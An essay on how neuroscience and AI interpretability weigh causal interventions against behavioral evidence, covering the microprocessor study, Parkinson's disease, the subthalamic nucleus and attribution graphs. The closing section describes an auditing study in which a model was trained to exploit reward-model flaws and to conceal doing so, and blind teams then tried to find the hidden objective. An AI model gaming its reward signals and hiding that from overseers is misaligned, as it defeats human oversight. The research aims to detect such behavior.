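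Lewis and colleagues, who manipulate circuits themselves, describe how one of them nearly drew a false conclusion from an experiment on mice that had become aggressive after living alone. Activating mossy cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus, made the mice less aggressive toward an intruder, which suggested that these cells inhibit aggression. But the researchers then found a chemical marker of recent activity in other types of neuron throughout the hippocampus, in a pattern common after seizures. When they went back to their videos, they saw that some of the mice had been having mild seizures.

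The manipulation reduced aggression, so the causal claim was true. Inferring the cells' function from that claim would have been a mistake, which Lewis and colleagues call the fallacy of the converse. If a circuit controls aggression, manipulating it will alter aggression. But a change in aggression after a manipulation does not show that the circuit controls aggression, since making a mouse sick would also stop it from fighting.

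A single behavioral test often can't show why a manipulation changed an animal's behavior. Suppose that silencing a circuit makes an animal less likely to approach a cue that comes before a reward. The cue may have become less attractive, or the animal may not have noticed it. Researchers tend to choose the interpretation that their own field prefers. For example, many experiments measure how much an animal freezes when it encounters a cue that used to precede a shock. Researchers who manipulate the hippocampus typically attribute a change in freezing to memory, while those who manipulate the amygdala often attribute the same change to fear.

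Automated measurements can misclassify behavior. In one shock experiment, some animals learned to cling to the wall when they heard the warning sound and dropped back to the floor once it was safe. Software that detects immobility would probably have recorded the clinging as freezing in fear.

Lewis and colleagues recommend watching the animals, using several different tests before claiming that a circuit has a specific function, and reporting what the animals did separately from what it might mean. They add that finding no evidence of an alternative explanation is not evidence that the circuit is specific. They reached the evidence claim through practical experience with circuit manipulation. They do not ask anyone to finish the behavioral work first, and in the mossy cell case a neural measurement prompted the closer look at behavior.

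### A microprocessor as a test case

It is hard to judge how much researchers have learned about a brain from an intervention, because nobody knows the right answer to check their conclusions against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I computer used this chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical one. Another team had removed the casing from a 6502, photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. They then built a simulation from this map that was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors.

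They also knew what a satisfying answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Its registers store numbers, and its arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. These parts consist of simpler circuits, which consist of transistors. The researchers asked whether standard methods would lead to this description.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

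| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

By Woodward's standard, each of the 186 transistors is a cause of whether its game starts. But no transistor on the chip is devoted to a game, so a neuroscientist who called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken. Each one belongs to a circuit with a simple, general job, such as adding two binary digits, and its importance for one of these three games is little evidence of which other games would depend on it.

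Their other methods were analyses of the chip's wiring and activity, and they did no better:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted transistors into types according to their connections. Some of the types made sense, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting did not explain how it works.
- **Tuning.** Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors then seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five examples they present is directly related to brightness.
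- **Correlations.** Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, although the group as a whole was far from independent. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons.
- **Rhythms.** Average activity in different regions of the chip fluctuated in ways that resembled brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical technique tested whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a part that holds results. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
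- **Summary patterns.** The researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them did not reveal how the chip processes information.

A brain differs from a microprocessor in many ways. Its neurons are noisy and come in hundreds of types, and when one region is injured, others can take over. Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand.

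However, the 6502 is a general-purpose processor, and Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in its program, not in the chip's circuitry. A search of the chip for parts that belong to one game is therefore bound to fail. Animals have no such clear separation between program and machine, and some of their neurons do have specialized roles. Jonas and Kording themselves mention single neurons in worms and flies whose loss markedly affects behavior.

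The study is also a weak test of intervention. The only intervention was disabling transistors, and the only outcome measured was whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording say that the results would have meant much more if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out. If it did nothing but add, the transistors whose loss produced wrong sums would be good candidates for the adding circuit. So their study shows that one crude intervention, combined with a crude measure of behavior, reveals very little, but not that better interventions would fail.

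Krakauer and colleagues suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin by studying the game's character movements, scoring and responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them. Studying the game would tell her what the chip has to do, but probably not how it does it, because a machine built to play only Donkey Kong, with no instructions to fetch or decode, could produce games that look the same.

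Jonas and Kording think better theory would most obviously have helped, because people who know that processors contain adders can look for one. That knowledge comes from computer engineering, and nobody would get it by watching Donkey Kong. The microprocessor study therefore supports Marr's call for a theory of the task more than the call for behavioral experiments.

### Filler verbs

Krakauer and colleagues take filler verbs as a sign that neuroscientists are dissatisfied with purely causal results. They credit the idea of filler terms to the philosopher Carl Craver. Their list of 19 expressions also includes "regulates", "shapes" and "plays a role in".

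Their complaint about these verbs is fair to many articles, but the list groups together verbs with different meanings. A researcher who writes that a circuit "is associated with" a behavior claims less than an intervention can show, while one who writes that it "encodes" something claims more, because "encodes" describes what the activity represents. "Mediates" can be quite precise. If N mediates the effect of S on B, then S affects B through N, which researchers can test directly by silencing N while S is on. A verb is filler when the writer using it cannot name a result that would count against the claim.

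The critics also hold that causal explanations are "qualitatively different" from understanding how component processes combine to produce behavior. Woodward's theory suggests the difference is one of degree. He thinks an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and a deeper explanation lets us answer more of them. Knowing that silencing N abolishes B lets us answer one such question. Someone who knows the barn owl's algorithm for locating sounds can answer many, such as which way the owl will turn if an experimenter slightly delays the sound in one ear.

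If Woodward is right, knowing an algorithm is also causal knowledge, and much richer than knowing that a circuit is necessary. Bickle then has no reason to stop at showing that a molecule matters. But the critics can't argue against causal explanation in general just because on-off experiments reveal little, since the algorithms they want also describe what would happen under various interventions.

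### Slow movement in Parkinson's disease

Bradykinesia, the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease, is the critics' best example of an effect with a known cause but no explanation. Medication that raises dopamine temporarily restores some of patients' speed, so there is little doubt that a lack of dopamine causes the slowness. But knowing the cause does not explain why a lack of dopamine makes people slow rather than weak or clumsy.

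One proposal was that patients slow down to avoid missing their targets. Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer tested it in 2007 with seven patients and seven healthy people. Participants reached for targets 6 to 16 centimeters away, keeping their peak speed within a set range, until they had made 20 valid reaches in each condition. At the same speeds, patients were as accurate as healthy people, so they were not slowing down to compensate for poor aim. But they needed more attempts, particularly when a reach required rapid acceleration and braking. The researchers argued that patients were reluctant to move fast because of the energy it requires.

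Panigrahi and colleagues followed this up in mice in 2015, using a task that required effort. In the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, they found neurons whose activity rose and fell with the vigor of the animals' movements. Suppressing activity there made the movements less vigorous. As mice lost their dopamine neurons, their vigor and the related activity in the striatum declined. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that this was interventionist research of the usual kind, but say that fully interpreting it depends on the earlier experiments with patients.

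Those experiments did give the mouse researchers a better question, but Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, challenge the explanation itself. They point out that very slow movements use more energy than movements at normal speed, because they take longer, and that patients with Parkinson's disease spend more energy on walking than healthy people do. Patients are also slow to relax their grip after squeezing something and have difficulty stopping a movement, neither of which saves effort. Herz and Brown suggest that patients have trouble switching between holding still and moving. They also doubt that people with severe symptoms could reach the required speeds without medication, however willing they were.

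*Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed* (2015) bears on whether patients move slowly because they are reluctant to move faster. The experimenters intervened on the situation rather than the neurons, by threatening participants with a mild electric shock. Patients moved 8 to 9 percent faster under threat, so they could speed up when they had a good reason. But healthy people sped up by 13 to 15 percent, so the result does not show that reluctance makes patients slow.

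This history counts somewhat against the critics, because the causal claim about dopamine has survived while the behavioral explanation they offered as a model of understanding is in dispute. Bickle could reasonably argue that the intervention produced the more durable knowledge. But the doubts about the explanation came mostly from further behavioral evidence, and the causal claim was safer partly because it was more limited.

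Neural interventions have since made the causal claim more precise. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, trained mice to press a weighted lever with the left forelimb. Destroying the dopamine neurons on the right side of the brain made the presses smaller, slower and less frequent. Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, restored the presses by raising the overall level of dopamine, but it did not bring back the subsecond fluctuations that occur in healthy animals. When the researchers used light to lower or raise dopamine for a second or two in mice with intact dopamine neurons, the presses stayed the same.

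As with the backup neuron, a null result like this needs further support. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, raises the possibility that weak effects in similar experiments reflect poor measurement of behavior. Liu and colleagues checked for this by suddenly requiring a larger press for each reward. The mice pressed faster and farther, so the measurements could detect a change in vigor. The light was also strong enough to get the same mice to repeat an action.

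Other results point to a larger role for brief dopamine signals. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute describes earlier research in mice in which a peak in dopamine cell activity just before a movement affected both whether the movement began and how vigorous it was. *A mechanism linking dopamine's roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation* (2025) reports that brief signals quickly change how readily an animal moves, and that the change lasts. The second finding may be compatible with Liu's, because how readily an animal starts to move is separate from how hard it presses once it has started.

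If a steady level of dopamine is enough for vigorous movement, then dopamine probably does not set the force of each press as the mouse makes it. Researchers who explain slowness by the benefits and drawbacks of moving would then need to find something else that adjusts individual movements. This result from manipulating neurons rules out some algorithms that reaching experiments alone would have left open.

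## Studying behavior and mechanism together

Research on slow movement in Parkinson's disease has alternated between studying patients' behavior and studying neurons in mice, and the results of each have given researchers reasons to rethink the other. Many neuroscientists think research should normally work this way, and that neither behavior nor mechanism has to come first.

Researchers who favor studying behavior and mechanism together propose different ways to do it. Some propose alternating rounds of behavioral and neural work. Others want to record both at once and fit one model to all the data. The most ambitious proposal is that findings about neurons should change how researchers divide up behavior, and vice versa.

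### Alternating, recording together and revising categories

Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, recommend a "behavior-to-brain-to-behavior" approach to studying decisions about rewards. Researchers start with an interesting choice, look for the mechanism behind it, and use what they learn to design new behavioral experiments. For example, one shopper may buy something on sale because the bargain is tempting, and another because she would regret missing it. The purchases look the same, but if temptation and regret depend on different brain systems, neural data could help researchers design an experiment that tells the two motives apart.

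Clithero and colleagues, replying to economists who thought they needed only behavioral data, agree that behavior could in principle refute any economic model. But nobody can collect data on every behavior in every situation, so researchers must choose which experiment to run next, and neural data can help them choose. Krakauer and colleagues argue similarly that behavioral hypotheses help researchers choose among countless neural patterns. Both arguments can be right, and since Clithero's scheme begins with behavior, the critics could also accept it as a version of their own "knowledge loop".

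Krakauer and colleagues twice cite *Interactionist Neuroscience* (Badre, Frank and Moore, 2015) among the works that support their case. But that paper argues for something slightly different, an exchange between animal and human studies. Biologists can examine circuits far more closely in other species than in people, and the paper holds that they need human research to make full use of that access. *Cross-species neuroscience* (2020) later proposed making the two kinds of study easier to compare, for instance by using the same tools in several species. Following this advice would not ensure that a laboratory measured behavior well in any of them.

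The case for recording behavior and neurons together has strengthened as recordings have grown larger. *Computational Neuroethology* (Datta et al., 2019) called for using machine learning to measure natural behavior in enough detail to compare it with neural activity. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai and colleagues (2022) added that larger recordings also need new theories. Povich defends a philosophical version of the idea in *Model-based Cognitive Neuroscience*. He argues that cognitive scientists cannot build their models independently of neuroscience, because knowledge of the brain's structure and knowledge of its functions constrain each other.

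*Neuroscience of Behavior* comes closest to the idea that behavioral and neural research should revise each other's categories. It presents behavior as short units that form sequences and neural activity as states that form trajectories, and infers from this parallel that the two are inseparable. The inference is weak because a statistical method that sorts data into states will find states in any data. A better test is whether neural findings have ever improved the categories that researchers apply to behavior.

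### The subthalamic nucleus and hasty choices

Surgeons treat some people with Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small part of the basal ganglia. Stimulating it can greatly improve their movements. By the mid-2000s, researchers had also reported that the stimulation made some patients' thinking better and others' worse, and nobody had a good explanation.

Frank (2006), in *Hold your horses*, added the nucleus to the computer model that his team had used to predict how patients learn from reward and error. In that model, the basal ganglia normally hold back every response, and a "Go" signal releases one of them. The new version worked like this:

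1. The cortex considers several responses at once.
2. If more than one is strongly active, the cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus more than usual.
3. The nucleus makes all the responses harder to release.
4. The delay gives the model time to take in more information before it settles on one response.

Lowering dopamine in the model produced rhythms like those linked to tremor. Disabling the subthalamic nucleus reduced the rhythms, which fits the benefit patients get from surgery, but it also made the model choose too soon when two responses competed. Frank had built the model from anatomy and physiology, and he used it to turn a vague concern about thinking into the specific prediction that patients should be hasty when two options are close, but not necessarily at other times.

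Frank, Samanta and colleagues tested the prediction in 2007 with patients whose stimulators they could turn on and off. The patients did the symbol-choosing task from the team's earlier research. Some of the new pairs were easy, with one symbol much better than the other, and some were hard, with the two nearly equal. People normally slow down for the hard pairs, but patients with the stimulator on did not, and even chose faster. Dopamine medication did not affect this, but it impaired learning from bad outcomes, a result other researchers have had trouble repeating.

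This round improved the description of the behavior. Doctors had used "impulsive" both for patients who failed to slow down and for patients who failed to learn from their mistakes. The experiment suggested that these problems have different causes and may need different treatment. Frank's team found the distinction through a circuit model, but they needed a behavioral experiment to show that it applied to patients.

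Response times alone could not show why people slow down for hard choices, however. They might demand more evidence before answering, or the evidence might simply arrive more slowly. Psychologists separate these possibilities with the drift diffusion model, which they developed to explain behavior, not neurons. In the model, noisy evidence for one option over the other adds up until the total reaches a threshold, and then the person answers. If the evidence grows at an average rate *v*, the two thresholds are a distance *a* apart, and the process starts halfway between them, then with a standard amount of noise:

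- the probability of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*))
- the average decision time is (*a* / 2*v*) × tanh(*av* / 2)

Some made-up values show what the model can distinguish:

| | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, high threshold (*v* = 1, *a* = 2) | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| Strong evidence, low threshold (*v* = 1, *a* = 1) | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
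| Weak evidence, high threshold (*v* = 0.5, *a* = 2) | 73% | 0.92 seconds |

A low threshold and weak evidence reduce accuracy equally in this example, but only the low threshold makes a person hasty.

In 2011 Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues used this model to analyze behavior and brain activity together. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while patients made easy and hard choices with the stimulator on or off. They focused on slow waves over the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that responds to conflict between options. They let the threshold vary from trial to trial with the strength of these waves, rather than estimating one threshold for each patient. During hard choices, stronger waves went with a higher threshold when the stimulator was off and a lower one when it was on.

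The 2007 experiment had shown that stimulation prevents people from slowing down. The new analysis suggested that it does this by breaking a link between the prefrontal cortex and the amount of evidence a person demands. The recordings could not have shown this without the behavioral model, because a threshold is not visible in a brain wave. The choices and response times alone could not have linked the threshold to prefrontal activity. According to Brown University (2011), where Frank and Cavanagh then worked, the team thought the regions might communicate through these slow signals. One of their ideas for treatment was a stimulator that detects a difficult decision and pauses until the patient has made it.

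Other experiments supported parts of this account. A Berlin team including Beyer, Kühn and Heekeren found that stimulation also reduced the influence of difficulty on patients' judgments about what they saw. In 2016 Herz and his colleagues reported that slow waves in the subthalamic nucleus itself reflected people's thresholds, but the relationship depended on how cautious they were being. Researchers then found that short bursts of stimulation reduced the usual slowing on difficult trials only if they came during a particular part of the decision.

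Recordings from single neurons have since complicated the idea that the nucleus acts as a brake. *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* (Branam, Gold and Ding, 2024) reports several groups of neurons with different patterns of activity. Stimulating the nucleus changed the monkeys' thresholds, but it also changed how they accumulated evidence and affected processes unrelated to perception. A commentary, *Unraveling the enigmatic role of the subthalamic nucleus* (Yang, 2024), matches the groups to three hypotheses about what the nucleus does. All three may be partly right, although earlier researchers had treated them as rivals.

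*Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys* (Branam, Gold and Ding, 2026) reports a similar result for decisions that also involve rewards. However, the model is changing. *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics under conflict* (Ging-Jehli, Cavanagh and colleagues, 2025) discusses theories in which the threshold changes while a person is still deciding. If it does, some effects that researchers attributed to evidence may have been effects on the threshold.

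The loop supports alternating between studies of behavior and mechanism fairly well. Frank derived his prediction from a circuit, and postponing the modeling until someone had fully described hasty choice would have been a mistake. The loop is weaker evidence that neural data can supply new categories of behavior. Researchers used the monkey recordings to split one supposed function of the nucleus into several, but they described each one with terms such as "threshold" and "evidence", which psychologists had developed from data on accuracy and response times.

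### Dividing mouse movement into syllables

An experimenter who studies hard and easy choices has decided in advance what the behavior is. That is difficult to do when a mouse is wandering around a box. Traditionally, a trained observer watches the mouse and writes down "walking" or "grooming", but Berman (2018), in *Measuring behavior across scales*, points out that this takes a lot of work and that observers differ. The method also assumes that behavior consists of separate actions, which researchers ought to check.

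Wiltschko and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, let software find the divisions. They filmed mice with a depth camera, which records the shape of the body as well as its position, and then:

1. rotated the images so that the mouse always faced the same way
2. compressed each image into a few numbers that described the mouse's posture
3. fitted a model with many short patterns of movement, each of which predicts the next posture from the previous ones
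4. labeled each moment with the pattern that explained it best, taking into account which patterns tend to follow which

The patterns typically lasted a few hundred milliseconds, and the researchers called them syllables. When they exposed mice to a chemical found in fox odor, the mice mostly combined existing syllables in new ways rather than producing new ones.

Markowitz and colleagues (2018) then recorded from the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that contains the "Go" and "NoGo" cells in Frank's model, while mice moved freely. Activity in both kinds of cell carried information about which syllable a mouse was performing and the order of the syllables. Damage to the part of the striatum they recorded from disrupted the sequences. This suggests that the region helps arrange movements, which measuring how far the mice walked would not have revealed.

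In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), Markowitz and his co-workers found that dopamine in the striatum rises and falls as mice move from one behavioral syllable to the next, even when no reward is offered. When they used light to trigger a brief burst of dopamine each time a mouse performed a chosen syllable, the mouse began to perform it more often. This experiment is a good argument for studying behavior and neurons at the same time, since software had to recognize the syllable within a fraction of a second to time the light correctly.

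The syllables also address one of the critics' complaints. Krakauer and colleagues write that behavioral work "needs to be as fine-grained as work at the neural level", because otherwise researchers cannot match the two. A syllable is brief enough to line up with changes in neural activity. But Krakauer and colleagues were skeptical of using machine learning on huge collections of behavioral data, and cited David Anderson and Pietro Perona as advocates of it. Both later coauthored Datta's call for computational neuroethology.

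Their skepticism is still partly justified. A syllable is a recurring pattern of motion, and finding that a movement recurs does not show what it is for. The dopamine experiment also does not show that mice divide their behavior where the software does. If the dopamine arrived at the right time, a mouse might also repeat a movement that began halfway through one syllable and ended halfway through the next.

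Berman warns against the common practice of calling such methods "unbiased". Researchers still decide how to represent posture and what makes two movements similar. They also influence how readily the model switches between syllables, and so how long a syllable lasts. He defends the methods on the grounds that the consequences of these choices are easy to see, unlike an observer's intuitions.

### Krakauer's worry about doing both

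Krakauer anticipated the suggestion to study behavior and mechanism together. He feared that it would change little in practice, which is why he made his remark about flying a plane while building it.

This has some merit, because journals reward work on mechanism more than work on behavior. Ghazanfar told The Atlantic that neuroscience journals reject behavioral studies for "not having enough neuro". Marina Picciotto, then editor in chief of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, said that studies that only describe behavior probably belong elsewhere, but that studies leading to hypotheses about circuits are more relevant to the field. Krakauer objected that this values behavioral work only "as long as it tells us where to stick the electrodes."

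Requiring every neural study to include behavior could lead to more rushed behavioral work. Krakauer and colleagues complain that articles already cram in so many techniques that behavior becomes "a hasty add-on". A separate behavioral study, such as the 2007 test of Frank's prediction, may do more to help researchers study behavior and mechanism together than one more measurement at the end of a neural paper. The field can combine the two without every laboratory doing both.

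The comparison with a plane is less persuasive. In one of the critics' own success stories, the electric fish, researchers did a good deal of their work on behavior and mechanism together. After Walter Heiligenberg traced the circuits for jamming avoidance, researchers typically studied the fish by distorting the electric field around its whole body. Fish interpret such distortions as signals from other fish. Prey disturb only a small part of the field, but researchers did not fully appreciate this until they had tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the sensory input their brains receive. When they tried small, local distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats local and whole-body distortions differently.

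Krakauer and colleagues tell this story to show, correctly, that the circuit work was incomplete without better behavioral work. But Heiligenberg discovered those circuits while the description of the fish's behavior was still missing something important.

### Keeping the behavioral evidence independent

A more serious problem arises when researchers use neural data to decide how to describe behavior. Suppose a team tries 40 ways of dividing a mouse's movements into units and keeps the one that best matches activity in the striatum. If each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to match by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one will appear to match is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. The team could then report that the striatum represents these units of behavior, even though the team chose them because they matched striatal activity.

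Wiltschko's team avoided this problem by defining syllables from video alone, three years before Markowitz and colleagues compared them with activity in the striatum. Weinreb and colleagues came closer to it when they introduced a new version of the software, *Keypoint-MoSeq* (2024). They compared it with rival methods partly by how well each method's divisions of behavior corresponded to neural activity. That is reasonable as one test among several, and they also used labels from human observers. But anyone who chooses the software because its divisions match neural activity cannot then count that match as evidence about the brain.

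The best protection is to test the categories on behavior that was not used to create them. If neural recordings suggest that researchers should treat two actions as one, or split one action in two, they should predict beforehand what else will follow. For example, they might predict that hunger will affect two similar-looking kinds of grooming differently. They can then test this in new animals, preferably with the behavior scored by someone who has not seen the recordings. If the prediction fails, they should give up the new category, even if it fits the recordings well.

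Joint models need a similar check. Adding brain activity to a model of choice will nearly always improve its fit to the data used to build it, because the model has more ways to adjust. Researchers should therefore set aside some trials and test whether the neural data improve predictions of choices and response times on those trials. An improvement would show that the recordings carry information about behavior beyond what the task provides. But a model with different parts might predict the same choices equally well, so the improvement would not establish that "threshold" is the right name for that information.

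Researchers could also test the names in the subthalamic nucleus. If one group of its neurons sets the threshold and another affects how evidence accumulates, silencing the first group should make monkeys faster and less accurate. Weakening the evidence by interfering with the second should make them slower and less accurate, as in the table. Researchers would need a way to silence one group at a time, but they could write down both predictions now. If silencing each group had the same effect on the monkeys' choices and response times, the distinction between the groups would be doubtful, even if their recorded activity looked different.

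Frank's 2006 model met this standard because it predicted, before anyone had run the test, which errors patients receiving brain stimulation would make. It did so without a complete account of how people make decisions. The standard requires a prediction to precede the experiment, but allows it to be based on a circuit.

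## Neural networks: hypotheses about behavior drawn from a model's internals

Frank worked from a simplified model of the basal ganglia because nobody can observe every cell and connection in a patient's brain. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can observe every unit and connection in them. If internal data suggest good hypotheses about behavior in any system, they should do so in these networks.

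Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's weights are the numbers its developers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a given text. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioral interpretability, which compares inputs with outputs without looking inside the model, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines activations and weights. Research on animals divides into behavioral and neural work in much the same way.

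### How networks differ from brains

Anyone with a copy of a model can read all its weights and activations. That makes networks a good test of Yuste's view that brain-first research has a poor record because neuroscientists could see too little of the brain. Unlike in the microprocessor study, researchers can also collect behavior easily, by typing prompts.

Researchers can also run a model twice on the same text and, if they fix its random choices, get the same activations and answer, whereas an animal remembers the first trial. They can then change one word and attribute any difference in the output to that word. Because such behavioral experiments are easy to run, researchers have little excuse for skipping them, but they also lose little by running them after they have looked inside the model.

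Developers know what they trained a model to do, whereas biologists have to work out what problems an animal's ancestors faced. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this knowledge to predict how language models behave. They describe an intelligent system by its goal, environment and computational limits. For a language model, these correspond to the training task (predicting the next word), the training data (text from the Internet) and the network's design. The training data play a part similar to that of the habitat in which an animal evolved. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and remembers places better than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on stored food.

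McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word would do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

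Both models are long out of date, but it still matters that the prediction came from a theory of the task, as Marr recommended, and not from behavioral experiments or the model's internals. Researchers who study neural networks can therefore draw hypotheses from a theory of the task as well as from internals, while those who study brains mostly lack such a theory.

However, knowing the objective is not enough to know what a model learned from it. McCoy and colleagues leave aside the later training in which developers adjust a model to suit human preferences, because the first stage is much longer. But later training can change a model's behavior considerably, so a theory of the first stage alone will be incomplete.

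### What Vilas and colleagues carry over from neuroscience

David Poeppel, one of the five critics, co-wrote *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024), which applies the critics' ideas to AI. He and his colleagues argue that interpretability researchers are repeating mistakes that neuroscientists have already made. In many studies, researchers find a component that affects a model's output but don't explain what operation it performs. For example, researchers located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as they expected. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers misjudged what the layers do because they had not specified the steps by which the model recalls a fact.

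They recommend explaining a model at four levels, which they adapt from Marr and Poggio, and use the recall of facts to show how:

1. Define the ability precisely. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. A model that can recall facts supplies the attribute when it gets the other two.
2. Propose an algorithm. The model might raise the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, combine the scores, and choose the word that comes out highest.
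3. Break the algorithm into basic operations, such as a memory that recognizes a pattern and supplies the information stored with it.
4. Find the parts of the network that carry out these operations.

Researchers do not have to complete the steps in this order, because a finding at one level can force them to revise the others. Vilas and colleagues allow exploratory work on a network's parts to guide the search for basic operations.

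They also think several lessons about evidence carry over from neuroscience to neural networks. One is that a behavior does not reveal the ability behind it. A network that sorts pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have something like a general concept of an animal, or it may rely on the backgrounds. Another is that proposed mechanisms should face severe tests, as Sullivan recommends for optogenetics. They want researchers to check explanations on the varied prompts that real users write, as well as in controlled experiments.

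They mainly criticize a 2023 proposal by Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, to study networks "without a priori theories". They argue that a researcher always chooses which components to examine, which inputs to try and which outputs to count. Poeppel and Adolfi had made the same objection to Buzsáki.

The objection is fair, but it does not show that behavioral work must come first. Vilas and colleagues conclude that neuroscience needed both approaches at the same time. They apply mostly the evidence claim to AI, along with a demand for better definitions. They think the basic difference between the two fields is that artificial networks have a more accessible substrate.

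### Planned rhymes and unusual arithmetic

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to draw hypotheses from a language model's internals. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute network to imitate part of the model using 30 million features, units that are rarely active and often easier to describe than neurons. They labeled features by reading the texts in which they were active.

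The team then traced how features influenced one another as the model produced its answer to a given prompt. The resulting attribution graph maps these influences for a single response. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to make one. Because the substitute model is imperfect, Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

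In one case, researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they inserted a different word at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

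The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans. In 2026 another Anthropic team used a different method and found signs of the same plan in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

This is a success for the reply because the model's internals contradicted what the researchers expected. People already knew that the model could rhyme, but the finding has further consequences for its behavior. If the model improvises, replacing the last word of the first line with a near-synonym that sounds different should affect only the end of the second line. If it plans, earlier words in that line should often change too. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but what the researchers found there is a good reason to run it.

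The second case concerns addition. People who add 36 and 59 on paper usually add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. The researchers think it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

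The model's own account was misleading here, and a researcher who relied on it would have looked for the wrong algorithm. But the critics never proposed relying on self-reports. Marr advised studying errors, and the two algorithms should produce different ones. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer 10 too low, and only in sums that require carrying, whereas a model whose rough estimate is off might be 10 too high or too low in any sum.

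A less famous finding from the same research supports the reply better. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that contained no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the team swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Someone studying the model's arithmetic probably would not have thought to test it on citations. Researchers could now test behaviorally whether the model finds the year by addition, by changing the volume number and seeing whether the predicted year changes with it.

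Lindsey and colleagues defend this kind of exploration by arguing that thinking of a hypothesis will often be the hardest part, and that testing it may then be easy. They believe they would not have guessed many of their findings, though they did not write down their expectations beforehand. They chose their examples from cases where their method worked, and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

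### Searching for behavior that someone has hidden

Selected successes cannot show how often a method misses something. To measure this, researchers can train a model to behave in a particular way and ask other people to discover the behavior. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The flaws included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem. The model learned to exploit some of the flaws through direct training, then began to exploit others that were only described in its training text. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

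Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, so the result does not show how much the activations contributed.

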